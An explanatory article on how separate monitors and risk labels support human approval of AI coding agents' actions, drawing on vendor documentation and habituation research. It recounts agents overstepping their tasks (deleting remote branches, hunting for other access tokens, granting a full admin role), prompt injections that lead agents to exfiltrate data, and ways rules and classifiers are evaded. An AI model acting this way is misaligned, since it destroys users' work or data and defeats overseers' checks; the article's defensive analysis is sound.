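# Risk labels on proposed AI agent actions: what a separate monitor adds to human approval

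## What is a risk annotation on a proposed agent action?

A risk annotation is a note that software attaches to an AI agent's proposed action for the person who has to approve or refuse that action. It can be as short as the words "high risk", or it can name the dangerous part of a command and list what the command would destroy. It is also called a flag or a label.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, send messages or spend money. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do this on a programmer's machine, often with the programmer's access rights. Both can ask for approval before acting. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a Manual mode in which Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Codex works inside a sandbox, a confined part of the machine.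 According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it asks before editing a file outside the sandbox or using the network.

The proposal is the exact action the agent asks to take, including its arguments. The reviewer is the person who answers the proposal. Vendors sometimes call a model a reviewer, but here the word always means a human. Risk annotations come from a monitor, which is a model or program, separate from the agent, that examines the proposal before it runs.

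### One command, two prompts

Suppose a programmer has spent the morning editing a billing module and has not yet committed her changes to Git, the program that keeps the history of her code. She tells her coding agent to "clean up the branch", perhaps wanting it to delete some leftover debugging files. The agent proposes `git reset --hard`, which sets every file Git tracks back to its last committed state. The command would erase her edits, and Git could not restore them because it never stored them.

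A bare approval prompt tells her very little of this. The specimen that Anthropic prints in its guide to Claude Code's permissions is for a harmless command, `npm test`. It consists of a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, the line "This command requires approval" and a choice of answers. With the reset in its place, and the answers cut to two, the prompt would look roughly like this:

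```
Bash command

    git reset --hard
    Clean up the branch

This command requires approval
Do you want to proceed?    Yes / No
```

Nothing in it is false, and a reviewer who knows Git well and remembers her unsaved morning has all she needs. But the approval line is the same for a test run as for the loss of a morning's work, so it gives her no help in telling one from the other. Here is the same prompt with an annotation (the file names are made up):

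```
Bash command

    git reset --hard
    Clean up the branch

HIGH RISK: irreversible
Reason: discards edits that Git has not stored anywhere
Would be lost:
    billing/invoice.py       modified, not staged
    billing/tax_rules.py     modified, not staged
    tests/test_invoice.py    modified, not staged

Do you want to proceed?    Yes / No
```

The risk level and the word "irreversible" in this annotation are easier to produce than the list of files, because they could come from a fixed rule about the text of the command. Such a rule would also flag a plain `git reset --hard` in a repository with no uncommitted work, where the command changes nothing. To list the files, the monitor has to inspect the current state of the repository. Anthropic writes that Claude Code runs `git status`, which reports uncommitted changes, before a command that would discard them. However, Claude Code passes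 the result to a monitor that decides on its own, and the documentation does not describe showing it to the reviewer.

Even a perfect list of files would not show what the programmer meant by "clean up". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a very similar case from the company's internal incident log. A user asked the agent to clean up old branches, and it listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern to match them and issued a delete. Anthropic wanted this blocked because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches.

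### The agent's own description

In both prompts, the line "Clean up the branch" is the agent's description of its own action, which is weak evidence about risk. The line appears in the same box as the annotation and is easy to mistake for one.

An agent's description of its proposed action is not an independent check, because whatever produces a bad command also produces the description. This applies to all four reasons Anthropic lists for why an agent might take a dangerous action. An overeager agent takes a harmful step that nobody asked for while pursuing the user's task. It is trying to help, so its description will be sincere and reassuring. An agent may also make an honest mistake about how far the effects reach, and its description will repeat the mistake. For example, an agent that has not noticed uncommitted files cannot mention them. In a prompt injection, instructions hidden in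 a web page or file turn the agent away from the user's request, and the attacker may also influence the wording of the description. Finally, a misaligned model pursues a goal of its own and has a motive to mislead, though Anthropic wrote when it introduced auto mode that it did not see this case in practice.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* why OpenAI built a separate monitor for Codex. The main agent is trained to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The monitor only has to decide whether a particular action should run.

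There is less agreement on how much of the agent's own text a monitor should receive. Anthropic removes the agent's prose, its descriptions of its tool calls and its tool output from the record given to the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode, so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to allow an action. When Anthropic left the prose and tool output in, the monitor did worse on a set of real overeager actions. With the tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for, so Anthropic chose to include the tool calls and the user's messages. This is direct evidence for distrusting the agent's framing, but the set had only 52 actions in the published results, and the experiment removed prose and tool output together rather than separately. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that the Codex monitor typically receives the updates the agent has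 shown the user, along with relevant tool output, but not the agent's hidden reasoning.

When an agent requests a credential from the password manager 1Password, it can attach a short reason. 1Password treats every field of the request as an untrusted claim and shows it to the reviewer as plain text. Reviewers should treat a stated reason like "Clean up the branch" the same way. They can use it to see what the agent claims to be doing and notice if the command doesn't match, but it is no reason to believe the command is safe.

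The maker of an outside tool that an agent can call may attach "annotations" describing it as read-only or destructive. These are not risk annotations on a particular proposal, because they come from the tool's maker and describe the tool in general. OpenAI has Codex ask for approval whenever a tool is annotated as destructive, even if it is also annotated as read-only. This rule makes sense because makers have little to gain from exaggerating their tools' dangers.

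### Annotation and gate

A gate is a monitor whose verdict allows or blocks the action without human approval. The same model could instead annotate the action's risk and leave the decision to a person.

Claude Code's auto mode is a gate, and it is now the built-in default mode on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. The monitor, which Anthropic calls the classifier, evaluates most shell commands and other actions that simpler rules have not already settled. Its default block list includes `git reset --hard`, along with `git clean -fd` and `git stash drop`, because the classifier treats them as discarding uncommitted changes. The programmer in the example would therefore normally get no prompt in auto mode. The agent would receive a refusal, in most sessions just the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", and would try something else. The programmer would get a notification and could retry the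 command with manual approval from the "Recently denied" tab. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to prompting her for approval.

Mistakes therefore have different consequences in the two arrangements. If an annotating monitor misses a danger, the reviewer still sees the unlabeled prompt and may spot the problem herself, but if a gate misses it, the command runs. A false alarm from a gate usually blocks one attempt by the agent, while one from an annotator takes up some of the reviewer's attention and may make her trust the next label less.

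### Irreversible, privileged, anomalous

Most of what monitors look for falls under these headings, and a single proposal can fall under several.

An element is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect with what is left afterwards. The reset is an example because it destroys edits that version control has not yet recorded. Irreversibility does not depend on how many lines change. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit project files in auto mode without consulting the classifier, since the user can review those edits through version control.

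A privileged element uses or grants more authority than the agent was given for the task. In another case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. The search destroys nothing, but a token found this way may belong to a different task, and the user never offered it.

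An anomalous element is out of the ordinary for this user, this task or this system. For example, Anthropic blocks by default the action of pointing a program's API address, where it sends its requests, at a third-party host that does not fit the task. The edit may be a single line, easy to reverse and within the agent's permissions. It is anomalous only relative to some idea of what the task should involve, so "anomalous" is the vaguest of the three headings.

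The vendors group risks differently. Anthropic sorts its default block rules into groups such as "destroy or exfiltrate" and "cross trust boundaries", while OpenAI's policy for Codex checks for data exfiltration, credential probing, persistent weakening of security and destructive actions. The headings overlap. Exfiltration, the sending of private data to an outside party, cannot be undone and often involves an unusual destination.

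### Four rates

Judging whether labels are good requires four quantities. The catch rate, also called recall, is the share of dangerous proposals that the monitor flags; the rest are misses. For a human reviewer, the catch rate is the share of dangerous proposals that the reviewer refuses. The false alarm rate is the share of safe proposals that the monitor flags. Precision is the share of flagged proposals that are dangerous, and the base rate is the share of all proposals that are dangerous. Anthropic publishes a false negative rate, which is 100% minus the catch rate, and a false positive rate, which is the same as the false alarm rate.

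People often confuse precision with the catch rate, but the two can differ widely. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 proposals are dangerous, a base rate of 1%. A monitor flags 9 of the 10 dangerous proposals and 50 of the 990 safe ones, so its catch rate is 90% and its false alarm rate is about 5%. The reviewer sees 59 flags, of which 9 are right, so precision is about 15%. If 100 of the 1,000 proposals were dangerous and the monitor's catch and false alarm rates stayed the same, precision would rise to about two thirds.

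All four rates depend on what counts as dangerous, which is hard to settle for the reset. If the programmer had written "throw away my local changes", the command would have been just as irreversible, but the programmer would have wanted it. The label "irreversible" would have been true, yet it would count as a false alarm if "dangerous" meant that someone should have stopped the proposal. How much harm an action can do is a separate question from whether the user authorized it, and a monitor can get one right and the other wrong.

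### What users of Claude Duet and Codex see

Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on October 21, 2026, according to its *Release notes*. Duet is an agent that works through a user's email, calendar and other accounts, including when the user is away. Before it sends a potentially sensitive message, makes a payment or deletes information, it shows an approval card. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* reports that the card shows the proposed action, its destination and its content, including the recipients. A separate automated check assesses whether each action matches the user's intent. Both the card and the check run outside the agent's model, so that content the agent reads on a web page can't trigger the approve button.

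The card displays the proposal in a readable form, which makes a wrong recipient easier to spot than in a string of code. But Help Net Security does not describe the card as showing the check's verdict, a risk level or a reason. When an action doesn't go through the card, the check determines whether it can proceed. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent* reports that the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode approves these actions. Another classifier checks outgoing messages for sensitive information, and if it blocks one, Duet can remove the information and submit the revised message for approval.

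Codex comes closer to a risk annotation in form. Its monitor assesses both questions that the reset raised, and OpenAI writes that entries in the Codex app can include a risk level and an assessment of the user's authorization, next to a status such as "Approved" or "Denied". Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead where Codex's policy allows them, high-risk actions need enough authorization from the user and no rule against them, and the monitor denies critical-risk actions.

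These entries come from Codex's Auto-review mode. By default, Codex sends approval requests to the user. If the user switches on Auto-review, eligible requests go to the monitor instead, which OpenAI calls "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The monitor returns its rationale to the agent, and the risk level in the app accompanies a decision that the monitor is making or has already made. After a denial, the user can enter `/approve` to open a list of up to ten recent denials and select one exact action for a single retry. The user then decides on a proposed action knowing how the monitor judged it, but the retry goes back through the monitor, which takes the user's approval into account and can still refuse.

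## How well do people catch dangerous proposals without a label?

People seem to be bad at catching dangerous proposals without a label, judging by an experiment that Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The company hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behavior counted. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no harm.

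Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

### What a person adds to the monitor

Anthropic reports the two totals, the number of commands that only the classifier stopped (800), and the number that only the tester stopped (6). The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

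| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either a person's refusal or the classifier's block is enough to stop a command, the two together stop 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stops 89.0%, so adding an unaided person stops six more.

The testers did worse on the commands that the classifier missed, even though a person knows things about the work that a monitor does not. They refused 5.2% of those commands (6 of 116), compared with 14.6% of the commands it caught (137 of 937). Because the 5.2% is based on so few refusals, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used, and if a few account for most of the 116, the evidence is weaker than the interval suggests.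 Still, we would expect this pattern if some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and classifiers.

The 800 commands that the monitor recognized as dangerous, but that testers approved without seeing its verdict, matter most for risk labels. The catch rate would have stayed at 13.6% if every tester had seen a label and ignored it, and would have risen to 89.6% if every tester had followed the label and kept the six catches that only they had made. The value of a label lies somewhere in that range, but this experiment can't narrow it down because no group of testers saw the monitor's label before deciding.

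### How far the result carries

Anthropic tested its own product and published the result in the post announcing auto mode as the default. It has not published the test commands. If they came from the same categories as the classifier's block list, the classifier had an advantage it would not have against dangers outside those categories.

The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose and less reason to read a prompt than a programmer with uncommitted edits. This probably lowered the catch rate. However, the swapped command did not follow from the task, so an attentive reader had a good chance of noticing it. An overeager action usually fits the task, which makes it harder to spot. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

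The fall from 17% to 5% over the session may partly reflect differences between testers rather than changes in their behavior. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random, and testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for instance by clicking faster from the start.

A catch rate alone is also a weak measure of judgment, since a reviewer who refuses everything catches 100% of dangerous commands. Judging the testers or the classifier fully requires their false alarm rates on the safe commands from the same sessions, which Anthropic does not report.

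In a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) accepts the main conclusion and considers confirmation fatigue real. He points out that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection. His example is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests, using a second package that secretly sends out the user's data. The fetch command looks ordinary. Anthropic's experiment used clearly dangerous commands, so its figures do not cover cases like this, where reading the prompt carefully would not help much.

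Anthropic also offers some evidence from real use. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. It rated each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This agrees with the experiment, but the users had chosen their own modes, and the percentages are shares of flagged sessions only. If the safety systems also flag sessions in which the classifier blocked something, those sessions would lower auto mode's percentage without reducing the number of harms.

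Despite these findings, Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The two may be compatible, because someone who knows that the next command will touch a production system is in a different position from a tester at the fifty-first prompt of a session.

### Approval in everyday use

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. This often-cited figure is weak evidence of approval fatigue by itself. If only 1% of prompts were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's monitor for Codex, which does not get tired, approves around 99% of the requests that reach it. Anthropic says that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

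By comparison, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they are quite willing to say no to the agent. But people reject plans because they want the work done another way, so the 39% shows that they read plans but doesn't measure how well they spot dangers in them.

Users also write rules to stop the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters, such as one that allows every command starting with `python`. Interpreter rules are hardly narrower than allowing any command, because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. In addition, 62% of users have either turned permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands,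 and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Trębacz and colleagues found the same behavior at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of internal Codex users allowed all commands beginning with `python`. They also describe users who switch to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox and the prompts, and users who approve commands they don't fully understand because they lack expertise, are tired, or both.

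Because of these habits, the 13.6% figure probably overstates the share of dangerous commands that human approval stops in practice. It is the catch rate for prompts that a person sees, and when a broad rule allows a command, no prompt appears and the person has no chance to catch it.

### Habituation

In psychology, habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. The standard explanation is that the brain builds a model of a repeated sight and compares each new instance with it. If the two match, the person responds from the model and pays less attention to what is there, without deciding to stop reading.

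In a three-week study reported in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) built an app store for Android phones and asked students to download and rank three apps each weekday. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app wanted. The researchers told the students never to accept four of them: charging purchases to a credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time and selling browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on the list before they started, and the researchers had warned them that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

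The analysis covers 102 students, who saw an average of nearly five warnings per weekday. Among those whose warnings always looked the same, refusals of the forbidden permissions fell from 87% at the start to 55% at the end. Refusals fell less, to 76%, when the warning's appearance kept changing. The students recovered somewhat after a day without warnings. In a companion experiment, the researchers tracked eye movements and brain activity over a five-day workweek and found that attention also declined, then partly recovered overnight.

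The students became habituated even though they saw only five warnings a day, far fewer than the dozens or hundreds of decisions that Anthropic says its prompts require developers to make. Over a third of the students' warnings also contained a forbidden permission, which regularly reminded them why they were reading.

The students began at 87%, while Anthropic's testers managed about 17% early in a session. The students knew what to refuse, and the warning stated it in plain English. A tester looking at a shell command had to work out what it would do and then decide whether that was acceptable. Habituation within the session cannot explain why five out of six testers approved a dangerous command near the start. Some may not have understood the command, some may have trusted the test environment, and others may already have been in the habit of approving commands.

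A habit of dismissing one kind of message can carry over to another. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, paid 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. After each picture, they had to click "continue" on a small box showing their score. Once, a browser security warning appeared instead, either after the first picture, before they had seen any score box, or after the fifteenth, when they had dismissed 14.

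One of the warnings, a request for the user's location, looked much like the score box. The odds of clicking through it were 2.6 times higher for people who had already dismissed the 14 boxes (roughly 46% clicked through, against 25% of the others). Warnings that looked different from the score box showed no such increase. To test whether people were just tired, the researchers showed some of them a picture of a yellow duck instead. Those who saw it late responded no faster than those who saw it early. The researchers concluded that the increase came from similarity and not from fatigue, though they note that people may also have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click.

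Agent approval prompts are close to the worst case for catching dangerous proposals, because the prompt for `npm test` looks just like the one for `git reset --hard`. Each time people approve a harmless test run, they get more used to dismissing the prompt.

### Rare dangers

A second effect is that people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) first demonstrated it in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, a study motivated by luggage screening and mammograms. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

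Most of this research uses pictures, and an approval prompt is a few lines of text, so the numbers do not transfer directly. The mechanism may. Signal detection theory, the usual account of such decisions, separates how well a person can tell dangerous from safe (the sensitivity, *d′*) from how much evidence the person wants before saying "dangerous" (the criterion, *c*). With Φ standing for the cumulative normal distribution, the simplest version is:

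```
catch rate       = Φ( d′/2 − c)
false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)
```

A hypothetical reviewer with a sensitivity of 2.5 and a neutral criterion of 0 catches 89% of dangerous proposals and raises false alarms on 11% of safe ones. If her criterion moves to 1, she catches only 60% and her false alarms fall to about 1%, even though her ability to tell dangerous proposals from safe ones has not changed.

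Rarity seems to affect how readily people report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the criterion when targets were rare, but no reliable change in sensitivity. Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, so the true effect could be smaller than the average.

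The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Because many real jobs offer no such feedback, Caruso and colleagues think laboratory studies may overstate the problem. People who approve an agent's actions get some feedback, but it is incomplete. When a reviewer approves a command and sees nothing go wrong, she learns to expect safe commands, even if that command quietly sent data to a stranger.

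A shifted criterion probably doesn't fully explain why Anthropic's testers missed so many dangerous proposals. If they refused ordinary prompts 3% of the time, as Claude Code's users do, their catch rate of 13.6% implies a sensitivity of about 0.8. With that sensitivity, even a reviewer with a neutral criterion would catch only about two thirds of the dangerous proposals and would refuse about a third of the safe ones. The calculation is rough because the two percentages come from different people, but it suggests that many testers either did not read the command or could not tell what it would do. More willingness to refuse would not have helped much in either case.

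Inattention may also be part of the low-prevalence effect itself. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays, with a T in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People missed more of the rare targets even without being told whether their answers were right, so the effect does not depend on feedback. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for much of the difference. Dewis and colleagues do not claim that it explains all of it, because in some of the data, the statistical models that left out a direct effect of rarity performed only slightly better than those that included one.

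Few experiments go below a prevalence of 1%, and dangerous proposals may well be rarer than that. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The swapped prompt in Anthropic's experiment was also rare, appearing only once in a session. After 50 harmless prompts, both habituation and rarity made testers less likely to notice it, so the drop to 5% doesn't show how much each contributed.

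Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argue that people faced with rare targets respond too quickly, and that many of the misses disappear if they can correct an answer. This is less reassuring for approval prompts, because the command runs as soon as the reviewer says yes. If the command is `git reset --hard`, noticing the mistake a second later will not bring the files back.

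Making people wait before they answer does not remove the low-prevalence effect either, according to the review of failed remedies in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's own experiments, it helped to plant extra targets among the real displays and point each one out after the person had answered. Many countries require something similar in airports, where software projects fictitious weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. An approval system could plant fake dangerous proposals in the same way. But when people searched for two different letters, the benefit went mainly to the one planted more often, and dangerous proposals vary much more than two letters do. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative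 control. A reviewer who had practiced on fake file deletions might well have approved that role.

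## How does a monitor find the risky parts of a proposal?

The text of a command often leaves out the fact that makes it dangerous. A monitor that reads only the proposal is then no better placed than the reviewer, and has to get the missing fact from somewhere else. Each of these four proposals leaves out a different fact:

| Proposal | What decides whether it does harm |
|---|---|
| `rm -rf build` (delete the folder "build") | Whether the folder holds anything that a fresh build would not recreate |
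| `git reset --hard` | Whether there are edits that Git has not stored |
| `git push` (upload commits to a shared repository) | Who can read that repository, and what the commits contain |
| Email `report.csv` to the company's auditor | Which data went into the file |

### Fixed rules

The monitor that needs the least computation is a static analyzer, which splits a command into its parts and checks them against fixed rules without running anything. It can determine some things with certainty, such as whether a command targets the whole disk or the user's home folder for deletion. Claude Code recognizes `rm -rf /` and `rm -rf ~` this way, and according to Anthropic, the classifier does not review them by default. A company can also write rules that block an action before the classifier runs, and nothing the user or the agent writes afterwards lifts the block.

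This predictability is the main argument for rules. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) writes that he remains unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection because they are non-deterministic. He would rather have a sandbox that sets fixed limits on file access and network connections. A sandbox also has an advantage over rules about the text of commands, because it limits what a command can reach however the agent words it.

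Rules that match a command's text flag some harmless commands and miss some harmful ones. A rule that flags every `rm -rf` also flags `rm -rf build`, even if a compiler could recreate the folder in a minute. Checking the location of the affected files as well as the command's name helps. In the mode where Claude Code accepts file edits without asking, it also allows `rm` on paths inside the project folder. It checks symbolic links too, so it doesn't automatically approve a path that only appears to be inside the project. But a location check can still allow `rm` to delete an uncommitted source file inside the project, which loses work.

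The opposite mistake is to miss a risky command because its form hides what it does, even if the agent didn't intend to hide it. Suppose a user wants Claude Code to ask her before every `git push`, so she writes a rule that matches commands beginning with those two words. Anthropic warns that this rule does not match `git -C <dir> push`, which does the same thing from another folder. A rule that lets a narrow command run unchecked can also let through an option or script path that its author did not anticipate. The command `python cleanup.py` contains no delete command, so an analyzer would have to read the script to find one. Even the script may not contain the full delete command if it assembles the command from pieces while it runs.

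An analyzer can at least detect when it cannot decide. Claude Code does this in one narrow case in PowerShell, Microsoft's command language. If a quote mark gives an argument two possible readings, Claude Code asks the user.

The same limits apply to code changes. A parser can show that a change replaces one API address with another, but not that the company owns the new host. It can also confirm that `pip install -r requirements.txt` installs only the packages a project lists. The classifier's default rules allowed such installs at launch. Willison objects that limiting installs to listed packages gives no protection if the list doesn't fix their versions and someone publishes a malicious one. He points to an attack of this kind on the package LiteLLM, which came to light the day auto mode launched.

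### Looking up the real state

A monitor can replace some guesses with facts by checking the system before a command runs. Before `git reset --hard`, it can check `git status`. Before `git push`, it can check whether the destination is public, private or on the user's list of trusted places. Anthropic added both checks after launching auto mode.

Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, said that the classifier might allow risky actions if it lacked context about the user's environment. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later found attacks that got past the classifier. Anthropic responded mainly by giving it more context, including the state of the Git repository, its visibility and rules for handling data. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but because Anthropic made these changes together, it is hard to say how much each contributed. In the related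 task of checking code changes, OpenAI reports that giving a model access to the whole repository and the ability to run code improved both recall and precision.

A look-up is only as trustworthy as whatever performs it. If the agent runs `gh repo view`, a command that reports a repository's visibility, the output does not reach Claude Code's classifier. This makes sense because the agent chooses which commands to run and an attacker may have written some of what they return. The classifier can use the repository's visibility only if Claude Code itself looks it up or the user states it in a message.

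The agent may also change the information that a look-up relies on. Git stores the address it pushes to under a short name, and `git remote set-url` changes the address behind that name. After that, `git push` looks the same as before but sends the code elsewhere. Claude Code therefore trusts only the addresses that were in place when the session started. At launch, its rule about declared packages similarly withdrew permission if the agent had edited the package list during the session.

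When Anthropic's classifier has no evidence of whether a repository is public or private, it assumes the repository is private unless the host and name suggest otherwise. This avoids many false alarms, but the classifier could mistake a public repository with an ordinary name for a private one. To limit the possible damage, Anthropic doesn't accept even a private repository as a destination for passwords or personal data.

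Codex's monitor can look things up for itself with read-only checks when context is missing, although OpenAI says that it does so rarely.

### Tracing where the data came from

Opening a file might show a monitor rows of figures, but not where they came from or whether the user wanted them sent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built for such cases. In its example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send the external auditor "summary totals only". A prompt injection in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. A few steps later, the agent asks to send the file to the auditor. Nothing in the proposal looks wrong, because the tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable.

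The monitor finds the problem by tracking lineage, the record of which earlier data and steps a file came from. A recorder logs each call the agent makes, with its arguments and effects, and ignores the agent's account of them. From this log, the monitor builds a graph whose links mean "derived from", "copied to" or "granted access to". When the agent writes a new file, the file inherits the ancestors of everything that went into it:

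```
ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(input 1) ∪ ... ∪ ancestry(input k)
```

The rule is deliberately cautious, because it keeps an ancestor even if nothing was copied from it. On its own, it would not distinguish a file of raw invoice rows from a file of permitted totals, since both descend from the raw rows. The monitor therefore also has to consider how the agent made the file, and the log records that an earlier step selected raw rows.

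Before the file is sent, the monitor works out the action's combined effect and compares it with the user's restriction. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown". It therefore doesn't treat missing evidence as evidence of safety, whereas Anthropic's default treats a repository of unknown visibility as private.

To test the monitor, Hossain and colleagues prepared 120 proposals that broke the user's policy and 120 matching harmless ones. It flagged 107 of the violations, missed 7 and answered "unknown" for 6, which gives a catch rate of 89.2%. It also flagged 5 of the harmless proposals. It caught 95.0% of the violations that were visible in the proposal itself and 86.2% of those spread over several steps. The researchers then removed parts of the monitor, or made its job harder, and repeated the test:

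| Version of the monitor | Catch rate for violations spread over several steps | False alarms among 120 harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.2% | 5 |
| Without lineage links | 60.0% | 6 |
| Without the user's policy | 37.5% | 15 |
| Without memory of earlier steps | 20.0% | 3 |
| Complete, against adapted attacks | 75.0% | 5 |
| Complete, with gaps in the log | 63.8% | 8 |

A monitor that judges each proposal by itself would miss about four in five of these violations. It does much better with a record of the earlier steps, and better still if that record shows which file came from which. Without the user's policy, the monitor misses more violations and raises three times as many false alarms, so general warnings about sensitive actions are evidently a poor substitute for the user's own rules.

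The order of the percentages is more reliable than their exact values. The 80 multi-step violations are scripted from 16 templates, with five variants of each, so they amount to far fewer than 80 independent attacks. Half of the test proposals were violations, and the monitor's precision, the share of flagged proposals that were violations, was 95.5%. If only 1% of proposals were violations and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, precision would be about 18%.

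Hossain and colleagues also used the monitor as a gate that blocked both violations and "unknowns". Runs that ended in a forbidden effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one small agent, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. The monitor needs no language model and adds about 24 milliseconds per check, but it depends on a complete log of what every tool did. When the log had gaps, blocking every "unknown" cut the completion rate for legitimate tasks to 76.7%.

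Claude Code's classifier traces lineage more roughly, from the session's record. Under its default rules, as Willison quotes them, code is not trusted just because it is on the user's disk. If the agent cloned the code from an outside repository earlier in the session, running it still counts as running outside code.

### Comparing the action with the request

In the invoice test, the monitor had an explicit policy to check against. Most users don't write a policy, only an instruction such as "clean up the branch". Anthropic and OpenAI use language models to decide whether such an instruction covers a particular command.

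Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first reads the session record and answers only yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. If it does, the second stage reads the same record and reasons through the case before deciding. The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets a few more dangerous actions through. It is the only stage that produces a reason that could serve as a risk annotation.

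The instructions tell the classifier to judge an action by its real-world effects rather than by how the command looks. A chain of commands counts as one action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges the contents of the script. This approach catches many disguised commands that fixed rules miss, because a language model can recognize `git -C <dir> push` as a push.

The classifier then checks the action against a list of things to block, a list of exceptions and the user's own words. Some blocks are absolute, such as the one on sending data to outside parties. The user can lift other blocks by asking for the exact action. According to Anthropic, "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, which overwrites the branch's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not. A question such as "can we fix this?" does not authorize anything.

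The classifier seems to be worse at judging consent than at judging danger. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it correctly identified the deletion or force-push but mistook something the user had said for permission. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) without mentioning force-pushing. This is a reason to show the judgments of danger and consent separately when the user reviews an action, since she knows what she meant.

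When one agent hands work to another, the record can also omit permission the user gave or show permission the user didn't give. The second agent's record has the first agent's instructions where the user's messages would normally be, so every task looks authorized. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the first agent delegates the work, while the record still shows whether the user asked for it. The classifier checks the second agent's actions again before the results go back to the first agent.

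### What the monitor should be shown

Anthropic lets Claude Code's classifier read the project's written instructions for the agent, but withholds the agent's prose and tool output. OpenAI gives Codex's monitor the exact request, a compact transcript of the session, and some of the agent's prose and tool output, but not the agent's hidden reasoning.

The main reason for withholding the agent's prose is to keep it from persuading the classifier. Tool output poses a similar danger because attackers can plant instructions in it. In Anthropic's example, a file tells the agent to send `.env`, which usually holds passwords, to a web address "for validation". The classifier doesn't receive this instruction, but it can still flag the action because the user didn't ask anyone to send her passwords to an outside address. Anthropic also suspects that a shorter record is easier to judge.

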